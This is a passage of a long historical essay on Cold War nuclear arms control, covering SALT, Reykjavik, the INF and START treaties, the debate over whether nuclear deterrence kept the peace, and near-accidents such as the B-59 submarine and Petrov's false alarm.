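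The freeze was only one cause of the MIRV race. The United States had deployed its first MIRVs two years earlier, and the Soviet program was already under way. But the freeze kept both sides from building more launchers, so their military establishments put more money and effort into what they could still improve. Kieninger estimates that after 1974 the Soviet Union added about 500 warheads a year to its ICBMs.

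The ABM Treaty should have made MIRVs harder to justify. Their official purpose was to overwhelm Soviet missile defenses, and the treaty kept those defenses very small. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, had seen the problem in 1970, when, according to Kieninger, he wrote to Kissinger that the Pentagon would have less trouble justifying MIRVs to Congress if the Soviet Union kept some missile defenses around Moscow. His worry about losing this justification suggests that the Pentagon also wanted MIRVs for other reasons.

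### Agreements made for other purposes

Cameron argues that American leaders used arms control to manage political dangers that also worried Moscow, including the future of Germany, the spread of nuclear weapons and unrest at home. Many writers have treated arms control as an effort to make a first strike less tempting, which Cameron thinks misunderstands what those leaders wanted. By that standard, agreements that left MIRVs alone look like failures.

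He interprets the 1963 treaty mainly as part of a settlement over Germany. Without atmospheric tests, West Germany would have found it much harder to develop a bomb, so the Soviet Union had less reason to threaten West Berlin. The United States balanced this restriction by promising to keep troops in West Germany. McNamara privately told Chancellor Konrad Adenauer that both their countries should "continue to expand their forces" under the treaty. If the aim was to settle the German question, the treaty lost little by allowing underground tests.

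The evidence about Nixon is even stronger. A few weeks before signing the agreements, he told Kissinger that he "couldn't care less" about SALT. He had first tried to use the talks to get Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War, and later wanted a success before the 1972 election. Garthoff, who took part in the talks, told the National Security Archive that the political uses of SALT probably mattered more to Nixon and Kissinger than limiting arms. *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter in a book about Paul Nitze, also says that they wanted a deal as part of détente, their effort to reduce tension with Moscow.

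This explains why leaders signed partial agreements and accepted gaps that arms control experts thought disastrous. It also fits the competitive strategy that other historians have found in the same records, since Nixon could want both a treaty, for political reasons, and an American lead in technology. Cameron goes further and argues that new weapons helped preserve the settlement, because without an American lead the allies might have doubted Washington's promises and built their own bombs.

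That argument is weaker for MIRVs than for the other weapons. Most of the evidence for it is what American officials said about their allies, and those officials had reason to cite nervous allies when they wanted a new weapon. A MIRV ban would also have given Nixon a bigger agreement to sign in Moscow. The American lead in multiple warheads was bound to shrink once the Soviet Union deployed its own on larger missiles, which could carry more of them. In April 1973 Kissinger warned Nixon that unlimited MIRVs could eventually put the United States at a disadvantage, and that would have done little to reassure West Germany.

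## Why deep cuts came only at the end of the 1980s

For thirty years, American and Soviet negotiators had at best agreed on how many weapons each side could have. In December 1987 their governments agreed to destroy an entire class of missiles, and in July 1991 they agreed to large cuts in their long-range forces. These agreements followed one of the most hostile periods of the Cold War.

### New missiles and a shield

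Carter and Brezhnev signed the second SALT treaty in June 1979. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and the Senate never voted on the treaty. By then the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20 missile against Western Europe. In *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, Savranskaya and Blanton cite Kataev's recollection that the defense minister and two or three senior party officials approved it without expert advice, under strong pressure from the designers and factories. NATO decided to answer with 572 American missiles. When the first ones arrived in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out of the arms talks.

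Reagan had meanwhile accelerated the American build-up. In March 1983 he announced the research program that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), to develop a shield against ballistic missiles, partly with weapons in space. He hoped it would make such missiles obsolete. Soviet leaders saw it as a threat to their ability to retaliate, because even a shield that could not stop a full attack might stop the few Soviet missiles that survived an American first strike.

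### The Freeze

The new weapons and officials' talk of fighting a nuclear war frightened many Americans. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms researcher, wrote a short appeal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Freeze campaign grew out of it. About a million people marched in New York on June 12, 1982. That autumn, voters approved a freeze in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot. The referendums covered about a third of the electorate.

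Critics objected that a freeze would lock in Soviet advantages, which polls found most of the public did not want. Even McGeorge Bundy, who opposed much of Reagan's policy, doubted that a freeze could settle such complicated issues. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, but the Senate did not, and weapons production continued.

The freeze campaign affected the politics of the build-up more than the build-up itself. Robert McFarlane, who became Reagan's national security adviser, said the White House feared that the campaign would weaken support for new weapons in Congress and hurt Reagan in the 1984 election. Reagan sent officials around the country to argue against it. He also had more reason to show that he was negotiating, and in 1982 he opened talks on reducing long-range weapons. But he did not accept a freeze, and by the time serious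 bargaining began, the campaign had lost much of its strength.

### Eighteen months without Soviet tests

Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. On August 6, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration dismissed the offer as propaganda. Time reported that Gorbachev wrote to Reagan in December, offering to let American inspectors into the Soviet Union to settle questions about cheating if the United States also stopped testing. He extended the moratorium several times while American tests continued.

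The White House said in March 1986 that nuclear weapons remained "an important element of our deterrent force", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won’t Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn’t*. This objection to a test ban would have applied however well the two sides could verify one. Verification was getting easier. In the summer of 1986, American seismologists set up instruments near the main Soviet test site under an agreement between the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

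US government analysts at FBIS (1986), which monitored foreign broadcasts, thought Gorbachev was mainly appealing to Western critics of Reagan. A secret Soviet memorandum, the Wilson Center's *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), partly supports this view. It praised the moratorium's political value and even chose a day for announcing its end that would suit the Western press. But it also raised concerns about the military disadvantage, since the United States had tested 23 times during the moratorium. It recommended resuming tests only after the first American test of 1987, and returning to the moratorium whenever Washington agreed to stop testing.

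The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. The evidence of Soviet willingness is stronger for the proposed test ban than for any other proposal for restraint since 1945, because Moscow had already gone without testing for a year and a half. However, a ban would have had less effect on the arms race than in 1963, because both countries already had reliable designs for missiles with multiple warheads and it would mainly have prevented new designs.

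### What each side brought to Reykjavik

In January 1986, Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. The plan looks less idealistic given that it came from Marshal Akhromeyev's General Staff. It would have removed NATO's nuclear weapons from Europe while leaving the larger Soviet army in place. Many American officials laughed at it, but Reagan welcomed it, according to the National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016).

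That September Gorbachev suggested a quick meeting, and the two leaders met in Reykjavik, Iceland, on October 11 and 12. He told his staff that if the Soviet Union did not compromise, it would be drawn into another round of the arms race and lose, because it was already "at the limit of our capabilities" (Blanton and Savranskaya, *Reykjavik*). The Americans expected much less from the meeting. The best result foreseen in Secretary of State George Shultz's briefing book was a limit on ballistic missile warheads between the American figure of 5,500 and the Soviet figure of 6,400 (Savranskaya and Blanton 2006, *The Reykjavik File*).

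Gorbachev opened by offering to cut strategic weapons by half, including the heavy SS-18 missiles that worried Washington most. He offered to remove all Soviet and American intermediate-range missiles from Europe and no longer asked to count British and French weapons. In return, both countries would stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years and keep work on space-based defenses in the laboratory. By the second day, they had agreed on a limit of 100 intermediate-range warheads each worldwide, with none in Europe. According to a Reagan Library summary, that limit would have cut the Soviet force by more than 90 percent.

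### One word

The State Department's *Cold War* (1986), the American record of the last session, gives the texts that the two leaders exchanged that afternoon.

| | Soviet text | Final American text |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 1991 | Halve strategic weapons | Halve strategic weapons |
| By the end of 1996 | Eliminate all remaining strategic weapons, including bombers | Eliminate all ballistic missiles but keep bombers and cruise missiles |
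| ABM Treaty | No withdrawal for ten years | No withdrawal for ten years |
| Missile defense tests | No tests of space-based parts outside laboratories | Whatever the ABM Treaty permits |
| After ten years | Negotiate what to do next | Either side may deploy defenses |

Gorbachev asked why the American text covered all strategic weapons in the first five years but only ballistic missiles in the second. Reagan replied that it would be fine with him to eliminate all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev said they could do that, and Shultz said, "Let's do it." Reagan suggested that their negotiators in Geneva draft the agreement. None of them discussed how to verify it or what Britain, France and China would do.

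They then returned to missile defense. The two governments disagreed about what the ABM Treaty allowed, so the American text would have let the United States continue testing under its own, looser interpretation. Gorbachev insisted on the word "laboratory". Reagan said that researchers eventually had to test their work outdoors, and that he had promised Americans not to give up SDI. Gorbachev answered that people in Moscow would call him a fool if he gave up his missiles while letting the United States test weapons in space.

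Reagan wanted to know why anyone would object to a defense against missiles that no longer existed, and Gorbachev could just as reasonably ask why anyone would need one. Reagan answered that some country might cheat, or a madman might build new missiles. He offered to share the technology, but Gorbachev did not believe him. The disagreement was a clear case of the security dilemma, since Reagan saw a defense as insurance and Gorbachev saw it as part of an attack.

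Reagan finally asked Gorbachev to give way as a personal favor. Gorbachev said he could have understood a request to buy American grain, but this was a matter of principle. The meeting ended without an agreement.

### What a world without missiles would have meant

Reagan's advisers quickly moved away from the most radical idea, eliminating all nuclear weapons. Four days later his national security adviser, John Poindexter, sent him a memorandum titled *Why We Can't Commit to Eliminating All Nuclear Weapons Within 10 Years*. Poindexter argued that NATO needed some nuclear weapons to offset the larger Soviet army, and passed on Margaret Thatcher's fear that the Soviets could otherwise "just sweep across Europe." He thought verifying the elimination of ballistic missiles would be "child's play" compared with verifying the elimination of all nuclear weapons, because one hidden stockpile would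 give its owner enormous power. A note on the memorandum records that Reagan read it and agreed.

Reagan still wanted to abolish ballistic missiles. *National Security Decision Directive 250* (in *Foreign Relations of the United States*), which he signed in November, sets out his reasons. Bombers and cruise missiles take hours to arrive, so they are poor weapons for a surprise attack but adequate for retaliation. If both sides had only these, neither would have to decide within minutes whether to launch. He ordered the Joint Chiefs to plan for such a world by 1996 without added risk or spending.

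The Chiefs replied that they could avoid extra risk or extra cost, but not both. Their summary, which Poindexter's successor, Frank Carlucci, sent to Reagan, put the extra cost at about $390 billion: about $110 billion for defenses, $139 billion for other nuclear forces and $140 billion for conventional forces. The Chiefs assumed that the Soviet Union would build up whatever the agreement still allowed. They expected it to have 450 bombers with 5,400 bombs and cruise missiles by 1996, and up to 2,000 more cruise missiles at sea. In *Elimination of Ballistic Missiles*, Carlucci advised against further work on the idea unless Moscow showed some interest.

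This estimate deserves some suspicion, since the armed services disliked the plan and the money would have gone to weapons they could use. But two White House staff members, Brooks and Linhard, also wanted to drop the idea, even though they were skeptical of some of the reasoning. In *JCS Response to NSDD–250*, they doubted that a world without missiles would favor Moscow, and recalled that the proposal had grown out of an idea from Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, who now called the cost unachievable. They advised Carlucci to "quietly close the door" because the Soviets would never agree. Shultz was almost alone in thinking that the country could afford the plan.

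The Soviet Union was very likely to refuse. In *NSDD 250 Response*, Gates, the acting head of the CIA, and his analysts noted that ballistic missiles carried well over 90 percent of Soviet intercontinental weapons. The Chiefs put the missiles' share of American nuclear forces at nearly two-thirds. The American text would therefore have eliminated almost all of the Soviet Union's long-range force but left the United States with a large bomber fleet.

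### Was Reykjavik a missed chance?

The abolition of all nuclear weapons could not have been verified, and it was probably never within Reagan's reach, given how quickly his own government and his allies rejected it. Moscow would not have accepted the abolition of ballistic missiles alone, and the American side rejected the Soviet alternative, which would have abolished strategic bombers too.

A more modest agreement would have halved strategic forces and removed intermediate-range missiles from Europe. Both leaders wanted this, and their later treaties showed that the two countries could verify large cuts. It failed because Gorbachev would not agree to any cuts without limits on SDI. His demand that SDI testing stay in the laboratory would probably have restricted the United States little before 1996, since the Joint Chiefs' own plan put no defenses in space before then. Reagan could have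 accepted the demand with some political damage, and Gorbachev could have dropped it, though a Politburo resolution may have limited his freedom to do so.

On October 30 Gorbachev softened his position, telling the Politburo that he would allow tests on the ground and in the air but not in space. When his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, took this offer to Vienna a week later, Shultz would not discuss it. Reagan might have refused it even in Reykjavik, because it still banned tests in space. On this account, Reykjavik is better described as a delay than as a missed chance, since both governments later signed much of what they had discussed there.

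### The treaty of 1987

In February 1987 Gorbachev agreed to negotiate on intermediate-range missiles separately. Sakharov, whom he had just released from internal exile, had publicly argued for dropping the link to SDI. Soviet engineers had also become more confident that they could defeat an American missile defense cheaply, for instance with decoys.

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on December 8, 1987. It banned all American and Soviet intermediate-range land-based missiles, nuclear or conventional. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Gorbachev also gave up the Oka, a new missile that his generals said fell short of the treaty's 500-kilometer minimum range.

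The inspections were just as new. Each country gave the other a detailed list of its missiles and their locations. Inspectors visited to check the list, watched the missiles being destroyed and returned at short notice to look for violations. American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors outside one in Utah. The SS-20 looked so much like the SS-25, a permitted ICBM, that inspectors used a neutron detector to tell them apart. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how this worked. The detector measured neutrons from the warheads, and the readings differed because the SS-20 had three warheads and the SS-25 had one.

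Soviet leaders had refused thorough inspection for forty years to preserve secrecy. Once they accepted it, some of the resistance came from the American military. Blanton and Savranskaya write that its objections helped delay the next treaty until 1991.

### From Reykjavik to START

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads each. Negotiators had worked out both numbers overnight in Reykjavik. The real cut in warheads was well short of half, because a bomber carrying only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many weapons it held. The treaty took effect only in December 1994, and the countries then had seven years to complete the reductions.

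Bush and Gorbachev signed START on July 31, 1991. They moved quickly to withdraw short-range weapons that autumn, partly because the Soviet Union was falling apart after a failed coup in August and both leaders wanted to keep its scattered warheads under control.

### Why the race turned

Many Americans credit Reagan's pressure, arguing that Soviet leaders gave up because SDI threatened them with a high-technology contest they could not win. White House staff made a similar claim in 1986, writing that SDI had brought Moscow back to the negotiating table, according to a note published by the State Department. Gorbachev's warning before Reykjavik that he would lose another arms race is good evidence for this view.

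Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, finds little support in Kataev's papers for the claim that the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) helped end the Cold War. The Soviet Union returned to the talks in 1985 with much the same positions it had held in 1983. That July it approved a large program of missile defenses and space weapons, but most of the projects already existed, and the arms industry had begun citing SDI as another reason to fund them. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov had concluded that even prototypes of laser and similar weapons were unlikely before about 2000. By 1987 the government preferred cheap countermeasures, including anti-satellite weapons. Podvig concludes that SDI added little to Soviet costs and made agreement harder.

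Kataev's papers are better evidence about weapons programs than about Gorbachev's fears, so SDI may have worried him more than its effect on those programs suggests. The American missiles in Europe probably mattered more than SDI. Gorbachev called the Pershing II "a gun pressed to our temple" and wanted it removed, but his predecessors had responded to the same missiles by walking out of the talks.

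Economic weakness also does not fully explain the timing. The military burden was heavy, and even the conservative Politburo member Yegor Ligachev said before Reykjavik that neither country could carry it any longer. But the Soviet economy had been in trouble since the 1970s, and Brezhnev had kept building weapons. According to Podvig, moving resources to civilian use became prominent in internal discussions only around 1988, after the INF Treaty. A poor economy gave any Soviet leader a motive to make cuts, but not necessarily to give up twice as many missiles as the United States.

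Gorbachev's beliefs explain those terms better. His aide Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in his diary in January 1986 that Gorbachev was taking the risk of ending the arms race because he had recognized that nobody would attack the Soviet Union even if it disarmed completely. A leader who believed this had much less reason to match every American weapon. Earlier Soviet officials had believed the opposite, and some of the generals among them were still in office.

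Peace movements and scientists influenced both leaders, but neither group could decide anything alone. After large protests in Western Europe, Reagan proposed in 1981 to cancel the planned American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Some of his officials liked this "zero option" because they expected Moscow to refuse it, so they could hardly object when Gorbachev accepted something very close to it. Velikhov's scientists told the Soviet government that SDI was unlikely to work but could not stop the arms industry's program of July 1985. The program lost support only after Gorbachev had serious negotiations to protect.

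Fear of accidental war may have done more to change Reagan. He took a more conciliatory tone toward Moscow in January 1984, after a Soviet false alarm and a NATO exercise the previous autumn had raised the danger of such a war. But he had long disliked nuclear weapons, and he was about to run for reelection against opponents who supported the Freeze.

Gorbachev's arrival therefore best explains the timing. Economic strain made him want cuts, and in return he could get the Pershing II missiles removed. As his test moratorium had shown, he also needed an American president who would sign. Reagan, unusually, wanted to get rid of nuclear missiles, and conservatives could not accuse him of weakness as easily as they could have accused Carter.

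### What became of the treaties

The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build missile defenses, and START expired in 2009. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in August 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026.

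## Did the arsenals keep the peace, and at what risk and cost?

The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals for 45 years without going to war with each other, apart from secret air combat over Korea. Whether nuclear weapons prevented a war is a separate question from whether preventing it required tens of thousands of them. Some of the best-known defenders of deterrence thought that nuclear weapons had kept the peace but that most of them were useless.

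### Explanations of the long peace

The historian John Lewis Gaddis gave the period its usual name in "The Long Peace" (1986). He credited the peace to several things besides nuclear weapons. Two great powers were easier to balance than the five or six of 1914, they lived far apart and depended little on each other's trade, and satellites let each see what the other was doing. They had also learned informal rules, such as leaving each other's spheres of influence alone. But Gaddis thought nuclear weapons had made leaders much more careful about letting a crisis escalate. In 1983, a group of Harvard scholars had compared this effect to a crystal ball. They argued that the emperors of 1914 would probably not have gone to war if they could have seen Europe in 1918, and that nuclear weapons let every leader foresee how a war would end.

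Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist, made the argument more general in "The Spread of Nuclear Weapons" (1981). A government that starts a conventional war may hope to win it, or at least to limit its losses. With nuclear weapons, any government can see without careful calculation that a few warheads on its cities would do more harm than any conquest could justify. Waltz concluded that war might become rarer if more countries had the bomb. Good Authority gives an example that supporters of this view use. Both superpowers considered attacking China to stop Mao from getting the bomb, but Chinese foreign policy arguably became more cautious once he had it. Waltz also thought that a small force was enough if it could survive an attack, so his theory doesn't justify an arsenal of 30,000 warheads.

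John Mueller, another political scientist, doubted that the bomb had made much difference. In "The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons" (1988), he argued that the memory of the Second World War would have deterred both governments anyway. A fall from the fiftieth floor is worse to imagine than one from the fifth, he wrote, but people who like being alive avoid both. Both governments had also been on the winning side and were fairly content with the result. Soviet ideology put more emphasis on revolutions in other countries than on invading them, and the United States had just shown how much its factories could produce in a long war.

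The obvious objection is that the First World War was also horrifying, yet Europe fought again 21 years later. Mueller blamed Hitler, whom he considered almost uniquely willing to risk another such war. Jervis replied that nuclear war, unlike even a terrible conventional war, leaves neither side any hope of protecting its own cities by winning.

Soviet evidence partly supports Jervis. According to Burr and Savranskaya, the Soviet military believed that its superiority in conventional forces could bring victory in Europe without nuclear weapons, while the General Staff concluded in 1981 that using nuclear weapons would be catastrophic. The prospect of nuclear war therefore gave Soviet leaders a reason for caution that conventional war alone would not have. However, nobody has found a decision to invade Western Europe that Soviet leaders reversed for fear of nuclear weapons, and they may never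 have planned such an attack.

Kugler, Organski and Fox (1980), in *Deterrence and the Arms Race*, pointed to cases that deterrence theory explains poorly. The Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in 1948, when only the United States had the bomb, and China attacked American troops in Korea in 1950, when it had no nuclear weapons. Defenders usually answer that the theory is about rivals who both have nuclear weapons. But both sides had them in the Cuban missile crisis, and only the Soviet Union backed away, so fear of nuclear war cannot fully explain what either side did.

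### Counting wars

*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) used statistics to compare pairs of countries in which both, one or neither had nuclear weapons. The odds of war were much lower when both had them, but disputes and wars were more likely when only one did. The paper also found support for the "stability-instability paradox", the idea that two countries confident of avoiding nuclear war feel freer to provoke each other in smaller ways.

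Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, re-examined the question with methods they considered more suitable. They found that pairs of nuclear-armed countries were not significantly less likely to fight wars, or significantly more or less likely to have minor clashes. Previous work had implied that such pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war, an exaggeration that Bell and Miller (2013) attributed to a computational error. They also noted that nuclear-armed countries have other reasons not to fight, since most are far apart and even a conventional war between great powers is very expensive.

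No historical record could support a figure like 2.7 million. If an ordinary pair of countries goes to war once in 1,000 years, a pair 2.7 million times safer would fight once in 2.7 billion years. Ten nuclear-armed pairs that had each existed for 40 years would provide only 400 years of observation, and the chance of seeing no war in that time would be about 67 percent even if the weapons had no effect.

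The same example shows why Bell and Miller's result does not prove that nuclear weapons fail to deter, since a real effect could easily go undetected with so few pairs. A later reanalysis, *Does the Bomb Really Embolden*, objects that their method treated very different pairs of countries as comparable. It finds only weak evidence for another of their conclusions, that nuclear weapons make their owners more aggressive, and better evidence of deterrence. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear Weapons as Shields*, studied all international crises from 1945 to 2000. They found that countries facing a nuclear power were less likely to resort to violence, but that nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred.

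These studies mostly count direct conflict, but much of the Cold War's fighting was indirect. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026) added a measure of indirect conflict and found it significantly more common between nuclear-armed countries. In Korea, Vietnam, Angola and Afghanistan, at least one superpower armed or supported the other's enemies, and millions of people died. If nuclear weapons kept the Americans and the Soviets from fighting each other, they may also have moved some of the fighting to other countries.

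The decades after 1945 may not even have been unusually peaceful. Richardson, whose equations describe arms races, also collected statistics on wars. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested Richardson's conclusions on 95 wars between countries from 1823 to 2003. Clauset defined a large war as one that killed at least 26,625 people in battle. There were 19 large wars up to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and only five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

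That apparent change could be due to chance, because the sizes of wars vary so much that long quiet periods occur even when the underlying risk stays the same. Clauset simulated histories in which that risk never changed, and the probability of a period at least as peaceful as 1940–2003 was about 62 percent. The pattern would have to continue for roughly another century before it could be distinguished from chance. His test covers the whole world, so it could miss a change that affected only the United States and the Soviet Union. But several quiet decades are not enough to show that something was keeping the peace.

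### Does the larger arsenal win?

Thousands of extra warheads may have been useful in crises, if they were useful at all. Strategists distinguish deterrence from compellence, which means using threats to make a rival give something up or change what it is doing. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig, 2013) argues that a larger arsenal helps even when both sides can retaliate. The side that expects to suffer somewhat less in a nuclear war can accept a greater risk of one, so its opponent is more likely to back down. Kroenig studied 26 pairings of nuclear-armed opponents in crises from 1946 to 2001 and found that the country with more weapons won more often.

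In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, published in the same journal issue, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) examined 210 threats meant to compel and found that nuclear-armed countries were no more successful than others. Nuclear weapons can destroy territory but cannot seize it as an army can, and few governments will believe a threat to use them over a minor dispute. This finding does not directly contradict the other study, which looked at the effect of having more weapons than a nuclear-armed rival, rather than of having any at all.

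Kroenig (2013) attacked his rivals' data in a blog post. He said some of their results implied that weaker countries were better at coercion, which he found absurd. A reader suggested that weak countries might simply avoid crises they expect to lose. Kroenig answered that Sechser and Fuhrmann's own tests had ruled this out. But studies of crises generally face this problem, because governments choose their confrontations, and the crises that happen are therefore a biased sample of those that could have happened.

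Kroenig's own result weakened when other researchers corrected his statistics. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), in *Survivability not Superiority*, explain that his data list each pairing twice, once from each side. If the United States wins, the Soviet Union has lost, so the 52 entries contain only 26 separate outcomes. Kroenig tried to correct for this, but a coding error grouped the entries wrongly. In his original analysis, the probability of seeing so strong a pattern by chance was about 0.3 percent. Fixing the error raised it to about 4 percent, and a better method for small samples raised it to 7 percent, above the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

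They also questioned some of the cases, such as the Berlin crisis of 1961, where the data listed France as a nuclear power with an arsenal of zero. In their reanalysis, countries with a secure second-strike capability did better in crises, and the size of the arsenal mattered less. This result is consistent with Wohlstetter's view, but they warn against drawing strong conclusions from so little data.

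More careful statistics would not remove the main difficulty. Gavin (2014), in *What We Do, and Why it Matters*, asks what counts as a nuclear crisis, and doubts that confrontations over Haiti or El Salvador can explain the one over Berlin and Cuba from 1958 to 1962. Researchers who study smoking can average over thousands of similar patients, but in nuclear history the exception matters most, and a threat that prevents a crisis never enters the data. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) notes that published studies disagree on whether nuclear weapons have no effect on crises, a limited effect or a substantial one. It attributes this partly to the choice of cases, because different crises work in different ways.

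Downes and Glaser (2024) take a middle position in *Compelling with the Bomb*. They find that attempts at nuclear compellence succeeded about 30 percent of the time, and they expect better results when one side could do far more damage than the other. The United States had that advantage during the Cuban crisis of 1962, with several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, but Ruiz and Preble (2026) argue in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* that Kennedy came out of the crisis convinced that superiority was futile. On its first day, he had remarked that the Soviets already had enough missiles to blow up the United States.

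Nuclear weapons plausibly helped prevent a superpower war, but this is unproven. There is much less evidence that the two countries needed such large arsenals. Nitze and his supporters could answer that the extra weapons reassured West Germany and Japan, a benefit that wouldn't show up in studies of crises. But reassurance depended on what these allies believed, and far fewer weapons might have satisfied them.

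### A submarine near Cuba

The weapons also created risks. On October 27, 1962, at the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis, American destroyers trapped the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine's batteries were running out, and its captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow by radio.

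Vadim Orlov, a communications intelligence officer on board, later described what happened next in an account published in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002). He said Savitsky ordered his men to prepare the torpedo and shouted, "We're going to blast them now!" According to Orlov, Savitsky then calmed down, consulted the political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and decided to surface. Many later accounts credit Arkhipov with preventing a nuclear war.

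In a 1997 talk, his only known public statement about the incident, Arkhipov himself complained that the story defamed Soviet commanders, according to the National Security Archive. He thought the danger came after the submarine surfaced. American planes flew 20 to 30 meters above it and fired more than 300 cannon shells, he said in remarks quoted by History News Network, and their searchlights blinded the men on the bridge. Arkhipov feared that Savitsky might have dived by instinct and that, once the submarine was under water, nobody would have stopped to ask whether the planes had been shooting at it or only near it.

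Peace News compares the accounts of Orlov and two other officers and finds that all three remembered Savitsky ordering the torpedo prepared and then changing his mind. It is less clear that he could have fired it. According to the National Security Archive, the officer guarding the torpedo on another submarine warned his captain, Nikolai Shumkov, that nobody could arm it without permission from headquarters. Shumkov did not want to use it anyway, "because we would go up with it if we did."

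### Three false alarms

On November 9, 1979, screens at the North American air defense headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. A technician had put a training tape into a computer by mistake, and the system sent the simulated attack to other command posts as if it were real, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. The warning center checked with its radar stations, which had detected no missiles, and the alarm was over within minutes.

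The best-known part of the story may be wrong. Robert Gates wrote in his memoirs that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was woken at three in the morning with news of 250 Soviet missiles, as Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012) recounts. But notes by William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, that were released in 2020 raise doubts about that call, and Brzezinski may have combined two alarms in his memory. After one of several false alarms, a report of a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon, Odom told Brzezinski that he had wondered what to do with "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, said that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

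The Soviet system failed in a similar way on September 26, 1983, less than four weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner. Satellite data indicated one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning center south of Moscow, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He thought an American attack would begin with far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new satellites, and ground radars had detected nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently triggered the satellites' sensors.

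Most of the details come from interviews Petrov gave years later. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) says that without him and Arkhipov there might already have been a global nuclear war. In Petrov's case, this is possible but far from certain, because he had no authority to launch anything. His superiors would have had to trust the satellites over the radars, and the ailing Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, would have had to order retaliation within minutes for a reported attack of five missiles.

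Six weeks later NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which its headquarters practiced releasing nuclear weapons. American intelligence saw Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland go on higher alert and load nuclear bombs onto some aircraft. A board that advised the president on intelligence concluded in a 1990 report, declassified in 2015, that the United States might accidentally have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles disagrees, arguing from Warsaw Pact records in "The War Scare That Wasn't" (2020) that Soviet commanders knew they were watching an exercise. Former Soviet officials have contradicted one another about how afraid they were.

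Both sides in this argument accept that some Soviet military activity was unusual. Leonard Perroots, the American air force's intelligence chief in Europe, noticed it and advised against raising the American alert. If he had advised raising it, the Americans and Soviets would each have had a real alert to react to. But the incident near Cuba was probably the most dangerous of the four. In 1979 and 1983 many people had a chance to check the facts before anyone used a weapon, while on the submarine B-59 a few exhausted men were cut off from their own government.

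### Accidents and luck

Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, searched American military records for such incidents to compare two theories, and published the results in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Some researchers believe that training, discipline and backup systems can make a dangerous technology very safe. The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that in complicated systems whose parts quickly affect one another, small failures will sometimes combine in unexpected ways. Sagan found that the details of the American record fit Perrow's theory better, even though the absence of accidental nuclear explosions seemed to favor the first.

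During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the alarm to sound as the order for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway.

Sagan also found that safety measures could add dangers. The Air Force kept a B-52 circling near its warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that if the base went silent, the crew could report whether it had been attacked. In January 1968 a B-52 on this mission crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If the plane had hit the radar, or if one of its bombs had caused a nuclear explosion, the crash could have looked like an attack on the base. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none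 of which caused a nuclear explosion.

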